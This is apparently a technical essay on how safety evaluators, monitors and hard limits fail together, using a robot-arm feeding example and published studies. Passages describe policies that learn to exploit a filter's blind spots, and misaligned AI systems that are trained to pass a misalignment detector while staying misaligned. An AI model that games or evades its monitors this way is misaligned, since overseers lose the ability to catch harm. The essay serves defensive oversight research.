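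Coverage doesn't always fall as driving improves. From C1 to C2, crashes without the monitor in normal traffic fell by almost half while coverage stayed at 0.76, so the car gained the full benefit of the better driving. C5 with the monitor was also safer than C1 with the monitor in every traffic setting.

Terrosi and colleagues present their results as proof that the problem can occur, not as an estimate of how often it does. Their car was far too dangerous for a real road, even at C5, and they followed only one sequence of training. The monitor could prevent crashes but could not cause one by, for instance, braking in front of another vehicle. They also leave open whether training on the monitor's alerts would make the loss of coverage worse.

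### Keeping a safety evaluator out of training

If training finds the errors of the evaluators it uses, designers could keep one safety evaluator out of training and use it only to check the finished policy or to veto its actions during operation. The policy then can't adapt to that evaluator's particular mistakes. The evaluator's miss rate may still change, though, as the car experiment shows, so engineers would have to measure it again after each round of training.

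The Alignment Forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* uses a hypothetical example to argue for keeping the detector out of training. Developers have a list of training methods, 90% of which produce a misaligned AI, one that doesn't pursue what its developers intended. They also have a test that 90% of aligned systems and 10% of misaligned ones pass. If they penalise failing the test during training, and a misaligned system needs only a small change to pass, the resulting system will pass, but the chance that it is aligned probably stays at about 10%.

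If they instead save the test for the end, discard any system that fails and start again with another method, the chance that a system which passes is aligned is

$$\frac{0.1\times0.9}{0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.1}=50\%.$$

Only 18% of systems pass, so achieving this improvement takes the developers between five and six complete training runs on average. The improvement also depends on what share of systems are aligned to begin with. If only 1% were aligned and they were twice as likely to pass as the others, the chance that a passing system is aligned would rise to just 2%. A commenter adds that the methods may not be independent. If alignment is hard, nearly all of them may fail, in which case discarding one and trying the next achieves little.

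For our robot, a reserved safety evaluator helps only to the extent that its blind spots differ from those of the evaluators used in training. In the blocked-camera example, a third evaluator of the same kind would catch more than half of the harmful runs that got past the other two. But if the elbow hid the pinched fingers completely, the third evaluator would catch none.

Training should include some safety information. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), which tested a small quadrotor drone, notes that using a filter to correct dangerous actions during training can eliminate violations at that stage. The controller also learns faster because it doesn't explore unsafe situations. According to earlier studies cited in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), a policy trained without the filter may repeatedly attempt unsafe actions once in use. At our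 table, the arm might keep reaching past the diner's face until the filter stops it each time.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) goes further and treats it as critical to use the same filter in training and in operation, because the policy then learns strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. This works well if the filter is right, but when it has a blind spot, the policy can earn the same score for avoiding overrides by staying away from the diner or by moving where the filter misses the danger.

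A reply to the forum post, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that some measures are more useful in training and others when kept out of it. For a robot beside a diner, the sensible compromise is to train with one safety evaluator and keep another out of training. The second evaluator needs its own labels, and if the designers have to split a fixed supply between the two, each will probably be less accurate. That loss of accuracy seems acceptable when the robot will train for thousands of attempts, because the table of 100,000 runs shows how quickly a rare joint miss can become common.

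The designers also have to limit how they use the reserve evaluator's verdicts. It remains a fair check if they discard a rejected policy and start over. But if they study each rejection and adjust the training until the policy passes, they are slowly training against the reserve too, and will eventually need a new one.

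## Which differences between evaluators reduce joint failure?

A safety evaluator kept out of training adds protection only if it catches some harms that the evaluators used in training miss. Designers can vary the random seed, the training examples, the base model, the annotators and their instructions, the sensor, or the whole method of judgement, and each change removes a different shared cause of failure.

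Accuracy alone is a poor guide to the choice. Suppose the first evaluator misses 5% of harmful runs, and a designer adds a second that misses only 2% but whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 with the first one's. The joint miss rate is

$$0.05\times0.02+0.3\sqrt{0.05(0.95)\times0.02(0.98)}\approx0.0102.$$

About 1.0% of harmful runs therefore get past both evaluators. A second evaluator with independent errors would give the same protection even if it missed 20% of harmful runs, because 5% of 20% is also 1%. That is ten times the correlated evaluator's miss rate. If the independent evaluator missed more than about 20%, the correlated one would be the better choice.

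### Seeds, training examples and base models

Using a new random seed or a fresh sample of training runs reduces joint failure the least. Eckhardt and Lee's model already allows for both, since its two evaluators come from the same process and differ only in these ways. In the blocked-camera example, the two evaluators still missed the same 1.69% of harmful runs, because the jug was in the same place for both.

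Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested several of these changes on AI judges that choose the better of two chatbot answers. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Asking some judges to score each answer before comparing them did not change how much their errors overlapped with those of judges that compared the answers directly.

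Changing the model family had mixed results. The correlation was 0.19 higher within a family than between families on one dataset, but slightly lower on RewardBench. For programs written by language models, Nogueira and colleagues found a clearer benefit from changing the model.

Pairing very strong models with much weaker ones reduced the correlation between their errors the most. Hossain and colleagues tested six leading models from four companies on 400 RewardBench pairs, and the models chose correctly 89% of the time on average. Errors of models from different companies correlated at 0.42 on average, about the same as the 0.40 among three Google models. The correlation between a leading model and a small model that anyone can download was 0.07.

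The small models were right 66% of the time. These averages still imply that a leading model and a small one would both be wrong on about 4.8% of pairs, compared with 5.3% for two leading models from different companies, because the low correlation slightly more than makes up for the small model's poor accuracy.

The drawback would be false alarms. A judge that is wrong a third of the time would constantly interrupt a robot if it had a veto. Weak judges can also outvote better ones. A majority vote of eleven models, some strong and some weak, was right 91.5% of the time, while three leading models from different companies reached 93.3%. It is unclear from the experiment why the strongest models share so many errors. Adjusting for how difficult each pair was for the small models barely changed the correlation on RewardBench.

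### Annotators, instructions and sensors

The case for using separate annotators and separately written instructions rests on argument. Experiments have shown that halo effects and faulty specifications cause shared errors, but they didn't count how many failures two robot evaluators both missed before and after their annotators or instructions were separated.

A different sensor can supply evidence that better labels can't. A force sensor in the gripper may register the diner's fingers under a plate when the camera shows only the robot's elbow. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) note in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that nuclear plants commonly use protection channels that measure different physical quantities, such as temperature, pressure and flow rate.

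The readings also have to stay separate after they leave the sensors. Littlewood and Rushby cite a 2008 accident near Learmonth, Australia, in which an Airbus A330 used a poor algorithm to remove spikes from its angle-of-attack readings. That software had no backup of a different design. If one program cleaned the readings for both of our evaluators, a mistake in it could mislead both, even if the evaluators were very different.

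The monitor on Terrosi and colleagues' simulated car had its own laser scanner, but it also followed written rules, so the study can't separate the benefit of the sensor from that of the rules.

| Difference | Shared cause it removes | What the evaluators may still share | Evidence for fewer joint errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Accidents of one training run | Data, labels, camera | Measured on language models, small effect |
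| Training examples | Gaps in one sample of runs | Labelling mistakes, hard scenes | Mostly argued |
| Base model | One network's way of representing a scene | Labels, camera, similar pretraining data | Measured on language models, varied effect |
| Annotators | One person's lapses and impressions | Instructions, recording | Argued |
| Instructions | Omissions in one document | Recording, common gaps in knowledge | Argued |
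| Camera or sensor | A blocked or misleading view | Labels, instructions | Argued, and common practice in nuclear plants |
| Method of judgement | The weaknesses of one method | A wrong idea of what counts as harm | Measured on software inspection |

### Choosing an evaluator for the other's weaknesses

Keeping two teams apart leaves the differences between their evaluators to chance. Deliberate diversity, which engineers also call forced diversity, means choosing the second evaluator because it is strong where the first is weak.

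An experiment on railway signalling software shows how much using different methods can help. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) analyses data from computer science students who searched two programs for planted faults. The 27 checkers read the code, and the 36 testers tried out the program's functions. Each program contained eight faults that either method could find.

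In the second program, the checkers missed 44% of the faults on average and the testers 49%, but they struggled with different ones. For example, 15% of the checkers and 94% of the testers missed one fault, while 81% of the checkers and 28% of the testers missed another. The table shows the expected share of faults that both people in a pair would miss.

| Pair | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
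| Two checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

The mixed pair did best on both programs, and on the second it did better than independence would predict. Replacing a tester with a second checker would have raised the pair's average skill but left more faults undetected. These figures come from multiplying individual miss rates fault by fault, so they assume that two people miss any given fault independently. The experiment didn't record what actual pairs found.

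Each method's weaknesses were also predictable from the type of fault. Checkers missed 70% of the faults that involved labels for a train's route and 33% of the others, while testers missed 29% of the route-label faults and 55% of the others. A designer who knew only these four averages would have predicted that a mixed pair would miss 18.8% of all the faults, almost the same as the 18.9% calculated from the individual faults.

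For our robot, this suggests sorting past harms into groups such as crushing, spills, cuts and burns, then measuring the existing evaluator's miss rate in each. If it catches most spills but few brief contacts, a force sensor would be a better addition than another camera-based evaluator. This only works for recorded harms, because a group missing from the records, such as cracked hot glass, would have no miss rate to compare.

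A complementary evaluator can be so weak that it helps less than repeating the first one. Suppose the first method misses 10% of one group of faults and 20% of another equally large group, while the second method misses 90% and 80%. The second method is relatively better where the first is worse, so their miss rates are negatively correlated across the groups. But applying each method once would leave 12.5% of the faults undetected, whereas applying the first method twice would leave 2.5%.

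### Limits on force, speed and distance

Physical safeguards usually use a different sensor and method from a learned evaluator. A force limit stops the arm, or makes it give way, when the contact force passes a set value. It doesn't use camera images, a base model or safety labels, so a blocked view or an instructor's mistake can't make it fail.

A distance limit has to allow for how far the arm and the diner's hand move while the arm stops. Suppose the arm moves at 0.5 metres per second, the controller takes 0.1 seconds to react and braking takes another 0.2 seconds. The arm travels 5 centimetres before braking starts and another 5 while it slows down. If the diner's hand moves toward it at 1.6 metres per second, the hand covers 48 centimetres in the same time. The controller would have to begin the stop when the gap was still 58 centimetres.

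Halving the arm's speed would still leave a distance of 53 centimetres if braking took the same time, because most of the distance comes from the hand's movement. A rule this strict would stop the robot for much of a meal. An arm that works right beside someone therefore has to rely more on low speed and low force, which make contact less harmful but don't prevent it.

A control barrier function is a more flexible way to enforce a boundary. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Certificated Actor-Critic*, define the safe set as all situations $s$ for which a chosen function $h(s)$ is zero or more. At our table, $h$ could be the distance between the gripper and the diner minus 10 centimetres. The controller then allows only actions that satisfy

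$$h(s_{t+1})\ge(1-\alpha)\,h(s_t),\qquad 0<\alpha<1,$$

where $s_t$ is the current situation and $s_{t+1}$ the next one. If $h(s_t)$ is zero or more, the right side is too, so the next situation must also be safe. The same argument applies at every later step, which means the arm never leaves the safe set.

With $\alpha=0.2$, the arm can use up at most a fifth of its remaining margin per step. If the gripper is 60 centimetres from the diner, the margin is 50 centimetres and must be at least 40 after the next step, then 32, then 25.6. The arm can move freely at a distance but has to slow down as it approaches.

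The guarantee holds only if the controller measures the gap correctly, predicts the next situation accurately and always has a permitted action. A diner who suddenly leans forward can violate the last two conditions. If the controller estimates the gap from the table camera, a blocked view can make the barrier and the learned evaluators fail at the same time.

ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine control systems, also addresses shared causes, using a points list for common-cause failure. In the 2015 edition, which a 2023 revision replaced, designs with redundant channels needed 65 of 100 points. Diversity, meaning the use of different technologies or physical principles, earned 20 points, so a design could pass without it. Physically separating the signal paths earned 15. The list covered matters such as voltage surges, interference and staff training, but had no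 item for shared training data or labels.

ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, covers safeguards that limit a robot's force or keep it at a distance from people. Its 2011 edition, since revised, required by default that no single fault in the control system disable a safety function. This requirement protects against a broken part but not against a force limit that someone set too high.

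### Littlewood and Rushby's bound

If one safeguard is simple enough to be free of faults, an assessor can multiply two probabilities without assuming that failures are independent. Littlewood and Rushby developed this argument after one of them helped to assess the protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant. It had a main system and a backup, either of which could shut down the reactor. The main system had about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly claim it was faultless. The backup was hard-wired and much simpler.

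Let A be a learned evaluator that misses a randomly chosen harmful run with probability $p_A$. Let B be a simple safeguard, and let $p_B$ be the probability that it is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one harmful run it would fail to stop. A harmful run can get past both only if A misses it and B is imperfect, so

$$P(\text{both miss})\le P(A\text{ misses and }B\text{ is imperfect}).$$

Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design, the same on every run. If we know $p_A$ already, learning that B has a flaw tells us nothing more about whether A will miss this particular run. The probability on the right is therefore a simple product:

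$$P(\text{both miss})\le p_A\,p_B.$$

If A misses 5% of harmful runs and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the joint miss rate is at most 0.05%.

The result still holds when some scenes are hard, because the bound already assumes the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails whenever A does. With two fallible evaluators, we would also need the covariance term from the difficulty model, which is rarely known.

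However, the 1% is the chance that B has a design flaw, not a miss rate. The joint miss rate is as high as 5% if B has the flaw, and zero if it doesn't, because B then never fails. The 0.05% is an average over these two possibilities. If a company installed the same force limiter in 1,000 robots, a design flaw would affect all of them.

The bound applies only if B is simple enough for a claim of perfection to be believable. A neural network trained on an instructor's labels is too complex for that, so the bound can't cover an ordinary pair of learned task and safety evaluators. Engineers can support a claim of perfection with a mathematical proof or thorough analysis, but a single failure in testing refutes it.

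B must also be able to make the system safe. Shutting down a reactor does that, but stopping a robot arm may not. If the arm stops while pressing a plate onto the diner's fingers, the pressure remains, so the safeguard would also have to release it.

Finally, the two safeguards may share a cause of failure, such as a sensor or a misunderstanding of what counts as dangerous. Littlewood and Rushby add a term $C$ for the probability of such a cause, and assume that the system always fails if there is one:

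$$P(\text{both miss})\le C+(1-C)\,p_A\,p_B.$$

In their example, $C$ is 1 in 100,000, $p_A$ is 1 in 1,000 and $p_B$ is 1 in 100. The total is about 2 in 100,000. Half of that comes from $C$, which improving either safeguard would not reduce.

### When the estimates are uncertain

The bound requires known values for $p_A$ and $p_B$, but engineers only have estimates, and both can be wrong for the same reason. Suppose they think $p_A$ is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, and $p_B$ equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%. The averages are still 5% and 1%. If $p_A$ is high exactly when $p_B$ is high, perhaps because the engineers misunderstood the hazard, the average product is 0.086% instead of 0.05%.

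Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012), in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, avoid having to estimate how closely such mistakes are linked. They take the engineers' confidence in each figure separately and assume the worst possible link. Suppose the engineers are 95% confident that $p_A$ is below 5% and 95% confident that $p_B$ is below 1%. In the worst case, both claims are wrong together 5% of the time, and both probabilities are then 100%. The joint miss rate is at most

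$$0.95(0.05\times0.01)+0.05(1\times1)\approx0.0505.$$

This 5% limit is no better than the miss rate claimed for the learned evaluator alone, because the small remaining doubts about the claims affect the limit more than the claims themselves do.

The limit is lower if the engineers can rule out the most extreme values. Suppose they are certain that $p_A$ is no higher than 20% and $p_B$ no higher than 10%. The worst case then contributes $0.05(0.2\times0.1)=0.001$, and the limit falls to about 0.15%. That is three times the original 0.05% but far below 5%. Finding credible upper bounds on $p_A$ and $p_B$ may therefore be more useful than slightly reducing their central estimates.

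Engineers can also settle for stating how confident they are that the joint miss rate is below some limit, instead of giving an average. Littlewood and Rushby describe a rule from Littlewood and Povyakalo that multiplies the claims and adds the doubts. In this example, the engineers could be 90% confident that the joint miss rate is below 0.05%.

### Hazards that a simple rule can't express

A safeguard can follow its rule and still allow harm if the rule doesn't describe the hazard. In 1997 an Airbus A300 on American Airlines Flight 903 went into a series of stalls and rolled violently. A monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data and reset part of the electronics. According to Littlewood and Rushby, the monitor worked as designed, but the readings were real. The reset blanked the cockpit displays while the pilots were trying to recover.

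A correct rule can also have no effect. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London ran out of fuel, although other tanks on the plane held plenty. A fault kept the fuel computer's commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system suppressed its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers did this to avoid false alarms. A force limiter at our table would lose its independence in the same way if it could stop the arm only when the safety evaluator also called for a stop.

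Ghanem (2026) makes a related point in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* about tools that check software by fixed rules. Their weakness is limited coverage rather than a lack of independence, since each tool misses faults outside its rules. Similarly, a force limit can't prevent the arm from putting a hot glass dish into cold water, and a distance limit around the diner's body doesn't cover a puddle on the floor.

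The gaps can easily account for most of the remaining risk. Suppose a force limit covers 60% of harmful runs and a learned evaluator misses 5% of harmful runs of every kind. Using the 1% chance of imperfection from before, the joint miss rate is at most

$$0.6(0.05\times0.01)+0.4(0.05)=0.0203.$$

Nearly all of that 2% comes from the hazards the rule doesn't cover. Designers could add more rules, but each one makes the safeguard more complex and makes it harder to believe that it is perfect. Learned evaluators are more useful for these hazards because an instructor can label a harm without writing a formula for it.

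### Recent robot studies

Several recent systems combine a robot's task policy with a separate safety critic, a program that predicts whether an action will lead to danger. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) tested such a system on a real robot arm learning to plug in a USB connector. Its critic estimates the risk of each proposed action and how much evidence supports that estimate. If the risk or the uncertainty is too high, a recovery policy trained on human demonstrations takes over.

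Each method trained in three sessions of three hours. The table shows the final policy's success rate and the average number of unsafe events per session.

| Method | Success | Unsafe events |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery policy (SERL) | 71% | 56 |
| Penalty for violations | 70% | 37 |
| Recovery policy, older critic that predicts risk only | 68% | 35 |
| Recovery policy, SEVI's critic without uncertainty | 66% | 32 |
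| Recovery policy, full SEVI | 83% | 15 |

Most of SEVI's advantage over the older critic came from intervening when there was little evidence. That helps with unfamiliar scenes, which are one shared cause of failure. It would do little in the case of the fingers hidden behind the elbow, because the image looks like hundreds of clean placements and nothing in it would make the critic uncertain. The task policy and the critic also use the same two cameras.

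The critic was much less reliable in changed conditions, such as new cable layouts or extra objects. The share of unsafe runs it detected fell from 92% to 73% on one simulated task, from 66% to 48% on another, and from 82% to 57% on the USB task. Shithil and Liu state that their system gives no formal guarantee against violations.

An ensemble of separately trained critics detected 63%, 34% and 43% of unsafe runs in changed conditions, compared with 61%, 38% and 51% for a single older critic. The ensemble was more accurate overall because it raised fewer false alarms, but it didn't consistently detect more unsafe runs. This fits the evidence from language models that repeated training alone adds little protection against shared misses.

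A safety check can also differ by looking further ahead. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, note that a walking robot may stumble now and fall several steps later. A rule that checks only the next step can miss this. They trained a critic to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot would stay upright over the next half second, and used it to change each action only as much as needed to keep the predicted safety high enough.

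The robot completed more runs under disturbances with this critic than with a learned barrier function that checks one step at a time, and both did better than a policy without a shield. Doubling the horizon to one second tended to make the results worse, because the critic became harder to train and intervened too often. At our table, a critic with a half-second horizon might detect that a glass is about to tip, but not that a hot dish will crack a minute later.

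Written rules can also be combined with learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) gave a simulated vehicle on a street grid rules about the cells next to it. A learned critic then estimated whether a whole manoeuvre, such as driving to the next junction, would obey the rules. On the larger map, learning the critic during training reduced violations by 87% compared with a similar policy without a shield, and by 83% compared with a policy trained with a penalty for violations. When the critic was trained in advance, there were almost no violations.

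Ascari and colleagues assumed that the rules were correct and the sensors free of noise. Their critic learns from the rules' outputs, so it extends the rules to later consequences but also has the same omissions. If the rules left out a kind of pedestrian, the critic would learn that driving toward such pedestrians was safe.

Xie and colleagues trained their robot for safety first. They scored each action with a control barrier function, so the safety critic didn't use an instructor's labels. Then they trained the policy to reach its goal better, allowing only changes that shouldn't lower the safety score. In a simulated pole-balancing task, one policy was safe in only 63 of 100 episodes after a short first stage, but in all 100 after the second. This restriction keeps the policy from trading safety for speed, but only for dangers that the barrier function describes.

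These studies counted unsafe events, successes or falls. They show that a separate safety check can help, but they didn't record how often a task evaluator and a safety evaluator approved the same harmful run, so they don't show that the two evaluators' errors are independent.

### People as a different kind of evaluator

Human reviewers may add more diversity than another model would. Almeida and colleagues' tests, which paired human-written programs with AI-written ones, suggest this, but people who now write code with an AI assistant may make mistakes more like the AI's.

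Ghanem gives another reason to expect different errors. Small image changes that reliably fool a classifier affect people only when they have very little time to look, and even then much less. But this evidence concerns deliberately altered images, not accidents at a table. It also doesn't show that people and machines fail independently, and Knight and Leveson's students had already shown that people find the same cases hard.

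The way a review is organised can remove the differences between evaluators. Ghanem cites an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. Even experts become less vigilant when an automated system is usually right. A reviewer who sees "danger: 3%" before watching a run may look less carefully than one who decides first. Ghanem reports that asking people for their own judgement before showing them the machine's answer reduces over-reliance.

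An evaluator for robots trained from human feedback has already learned from people, so a human reviewer with the same view and knowledge as the instructor may repeat the instructor's mistakes. Using a person instead of a model helps most when that person has different information or expertise, as a cook would when reviewing how a robot handles hot dishes.

The diner is best placed to notice a pinch because they can feel it. A stop button within reach would not depend on the camera or the instructor's labels, and it could cover harms that nobody had written a rule for. It would work only after the diner noticed something wrong, and only if they had a hand free. Like the force limiter, it would also have to make the arm release the diner's fingers, not just stop.

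## How can joint failure be measured?

A developer who wants to know how often two evaluators fail together has to count the cases. A search of the main preprint archive for machine-learning research found no study that counts how often a separately trained task evaluator and safety evaluator both miss the same harmful run, in robots or in language models. The search covered only that archive, so such a study may exist elsewhere. Counting them is simple but requires many harmful runs.

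### Staging harm with a known outcome

The developer must know what happened in each run without relying on either evaluator or the instructor. At our table, a dummy can take the diner's place, with pressure sensors in its hand to detect pinches and a moisture sensor in its lap to detect spills. The developer stages pinches and spills, gives both evaluators only the recordings they would normally receive, and writes down both verdicts. The approval cutoffs have to stay fixed because adjusting them later could hide joint misses.

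A count of joint failures should include only runs that both evaluators should mark down. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a set of simulated robot tasks, scores each run separately for task success and for safety, so runs that are both unsafe and unsuccessful are easy to pick out. Unsafe successes, such as the blow to the wrist, should be counted separately, for the safety evaluator alone.

Simulated tests are cheaper and can't injure anyone. In *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, Wang, Xu and Huang (2026) generated 2,940 episodes in which a robot shares a home with a person. At every step, the simulator recorded whether the robot was touching the person or the surroundings. Frequent readings also matter on real robots, because dangerous contact can be brief. In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, a dangerous spike in contact force was over within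 a single control step.

The reference can also be wrong. *SafeManip* (2026) compared its automatic safety monitor's verdicts with a human review of 100 cases, and the reviewer confirmed all of them. The monitor had flagged 81 of the cases as violations and passed 19 as safe. The 19 matter more here, because a harm missing from the reference is not counted. With so few cases, the error rate among safe verdicts could still be as high as 15%, at 95% confidence.

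Using another AI model as the reference is riskier. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that estimates the probability that a chatbot's answer is harmful. In an audit of answers that Jev had confidently passed but a second model had flagged, only 13.3% were harmful according to the final human labels, so relying on the second model would have greatly overstated Jev's misses. The two human annotators also agreed only weakly. A pressure sensor avoids most of this uncertainty, although someone still has to decide how much pressure counts as harm.

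### The two-by-two table

Suppose the developer stages 400 harmful runs and gets these results:

| | Safety evaluator misses | Safety evaluator catches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task evaluator misses | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Task evaluator catches | 8 | 352 | 360 |
| Total | 20 | 380 | 400 |

The joint miss rate is 12 in 400, or 3%. The separate miss rates are 10% and 5%, so independent evaluators would both miss 0.5%, or 2 runs. The ratio of the two is

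$$\frac{12/400}{(40/400)(20/400)}=6.$$

The third figure to calculate is the safety evaluator's miss rate when the task evaluator also misses the harm. That rate is 30% (12 of 40 runs), compared with 2.2% (8 of 360) when the task evaluator catches the harm. A designer who relied on the safety evaluator's overall miss rate of 5% would badly overestimate how well it works as a backup.

| Measure | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
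|---|---|---|
| Joint miss rate | 3% | 1.6% to 5.2% |
| Ratio to the independent prediction | 6 | about 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Safety evaluator's miss rate after a task evaluator's miss | 30% | 17% to 47% |

The intervals are wide, but even the lower bound for the ratio is far above 1. By Fisher's exact test, the chance of at least this much overlap would be less than one in a million if the 40 misses and the 20 misses had fallen on runs at random.

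Some evaluators can also flag a run for human review instead of approving or rejecting it. In Yang's test of AI judges, one judge missed 1.4% of harmful actions if its flags counted as catches, and 9.8% if they counted as misses. Changing how flags were counted reversed five of the study's conclusions. At our table, a flag should count as a catch only if someone will respond to it before the arm moves.

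### How many trials are enough

If no joint misses appear in $n$ independent trials, the highest joint miss rate $p$ still compatible with the result at 95% confidence satisfies $(1-p)^n=0.05$. To put the rate below 0.25%, which is what two independent evaluators with 5% miss rates would achieve, the developer needs

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-0.0025)}\approx1{,}197$$

harmful trials. If one ordinary run in 1,000 were harmful, collecting that many without staging them would take about 1.2 million runs.

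A pair whose true rate was 0.25% would average three joint misses in 1,200 trials, so it would rarely pass. One joint miss raises the requirement to about 1,900 trials, and two raise it to about 2,500. The developer should choose the number of trials in advance instead of adding more until the result looks good.

Finding no joint failures in a small test proves little. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) tested two monitors on 10 failed attempts by a real robot to push a chair. One monitor checked whether the robot's successive plans were consistent, and the other used a vision-language model to check for progress. The first missed two failures and the second missed a different one. With only 10 trials, the true rate of joint misses could still be as high as 26%, and misses distributed at random would have had an 80% chance of not overlapping.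 Both monitors were also designed to detect task failure, not harm.

Showing that two evaluators are independent takes more evidence than failing to find a connection between them. Yang used the odds ratio, which divides one evaluator's odds of missing a harmful action when the other has missed it by its odds when the other has caught it. A ratio of 1 means independence, and Yang required evidence that the ratio lay between 0.5 and 2. None of the four pairs that combined fixed rules with an AI judge met this standard on 560 harmful actions. For three of them, the interval around the measured ratio would have been too wide even if that ratio had been exactly 1.

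Repeats of one scene don't count as independent trials. Wang, Xu and Huang's 2,940 episodes come from 980 combinations of home, task and random seed, each run with three different human figures. If a developer filmed 60 scenes 20 times each, and the correlation between repeats was 0.5, the 1,200 trials would be worth only

$$\frac{1{,}200}{1+19(0.5)}\approx114$$

independent ones. Lee, Moon and colleagues faced the same problem because they had eight answers to each prompt. They calculated their intervals by resampling whole prompts, and a robot developer can resample whole scenes.

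Difficult scenes will probably be more common in the staged trials than in service. To estimate the joint miss rate in service, the developer should calculate the rate for each kind of scene and weight the results by how often harm occurs in each kind in service.

### Why accuracy and agreement can't replace the count

If 1% of runs are harmful, an evaluator that approves every run is 99% accurate. Two such evaluators agree on every run and miss every harmful one.

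Less extreme evaluators can mislead in the same way. *PROVE* (2026) reports on a task evaluator that correctly judged 96.8% of 6,500 robot runs but approved 160 of the 2,738 failures (5.8%). Neither figure shows whether a safety evaluator would have caught those 160 runs.

Measuring agreement only on harmful runs doesn't help, because for fixed miss rates, higher agreement on those runs means less protection. In the table of 400 trials, the evaluators agree on 364 runs, or 91%. If they had the same individual miss rates but only the 2 joint misses expected under independence, they would agree on 344, or 86%.

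Making one evaluator more accurate may not help the pair either. When Yang added rules about cloud computing to a rule-based check, its miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%. But the new rules caught none of the harmful actions that any group of three AI judges had missed.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) plots chatbot answers by their reward and cost scores. Afrin and Shihab proved that scores alone can't reveal a shared error, so a plot like this can't show joint misses either.

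### The nearest published counts

Some studies have counted joint failures for evaluators that both judge safety. In a set of 267 chatbot answers that people had labelled harmful, Lee, Moon and colleagues found that Jev confidently passed 30 and Llama-Guard-3, a safety classifier from Meta, confidently passed about 29 (10.9%). The two evaluators passed 15 of the same answers, compared with about 3 expected if their errors were independent. Llama-Guard-3 therefore passed half of the answers that Jev had passed, but only about 6% of the others.

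Among answers collected late in a chatbot's training, Jev confidently passed 10 that were harmful according to the final human labels. Two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each caught at most one of them. Ten answers are too few to estimate a reliable rate.

Pairs of evaluators that used different methods did better in Yang's test. A rule-based check missed 13.4% of 560 harmful actions, one AI judge missed 10.5%, and both missed the same 7 actions. That joint rate of 1.3% is close to the 1.4% that independence predicts, although the 95% interval runs from 0.5% to 2.6%. On risky code snippets from another research team, where every evaluator missed most cases, similar pairs were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. These tests involved typed commands, so their rates can't be used as estimates for robots. But they show that counting joint misses is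 practical and can distinguish a useful pair from a redundant one.

### Finding the shared cause

To find out why the evaluators at our table fail together, the developer can first sort the 400 trials by scene.

| Scene | Trials | Task evaluator misses | Safety evaluator misses | Both miss | Both miss, if independent within the scene type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 300 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 0.16 |
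| Blocked view | 100 | 28 | 16 | 12 | 4.48 |
| All | 400 | 40 | 20 | 12 | 4.64 |

All 12 joint misses occurred when something blocked the view. Sorting the scenes by whether the view was blocked raises the number of joint misses expected under independence from 2 to 4.64, which explains about a quarter of the excess. The rest could come from differences among the blocked scenes or from the instructor's mistakes in labelling them.

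Real evaluators' errors also cluster this way. The evaluator in *PROVE* made 157 of its 206 errors on 5 of 65 actions, such as closing a fridge or turning on a microwave. The vision-language models that Wang and colleagues tested recognised 39% of the robot's collisions with a person but only 21% of its collisions with the surroundings. A human expert who watched through cameras on the robot's arm and the person's head also did worst on collisions with the surroundings. An instructor with the same camera views might therefore mislabel the same scenes that the evaluators often misjudge.

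The comparison must use similar cases, because evaluators that lean the same way will often agree anyway. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) made this comparison for models that grade text. It used each language model's verdicts on other items with the same criterion and correct grade to predict how often that model would repeat another model's confident errors. The predicted rate was 47.9%, but the language models repeated those errors in 86.5% of their verdicts.

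Sorting cases can suggest a cause of joint misses but not prove it. Yang estimated that difficult cases accounted for 32% to 62% of the AI judges' excess joint misses, depending on how the calculation measured difficulty and treated requests for review.

The developer therefore needs an experiment that changes one shared input at a time. The task evaluator and the 400 staged runs stay the same, and each new version of the safety evaluator differs in one respect:

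- New annotators label the same recordings.
- Training starts from a different base model but uses the same labels.
- An overhead camera replaces the table camera, with the labels unchanged.

Retraining alone will change a few verdicts, so the developer also needs a control version that differs from the original only in its random seed. Suppose the control still has about 12 joint misses with the task evaluator, while the version with the overhead camera has 4, because nine of the original joint misses are gone and one is new. If the new camera made no difference, a split at least as uneven as nine to one would happen about 2% of the time, so the table camera is probably a shared cause of the two evaluators' misses.

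The camera could still be contributing to the failures even if changing it brings no improvement. The overhead view may show the trapped fingers clearly, but if those runs keep their old "safe" labels, the new evaluator will still learn to approve them. The developer would then have to change the camera and the labels together.

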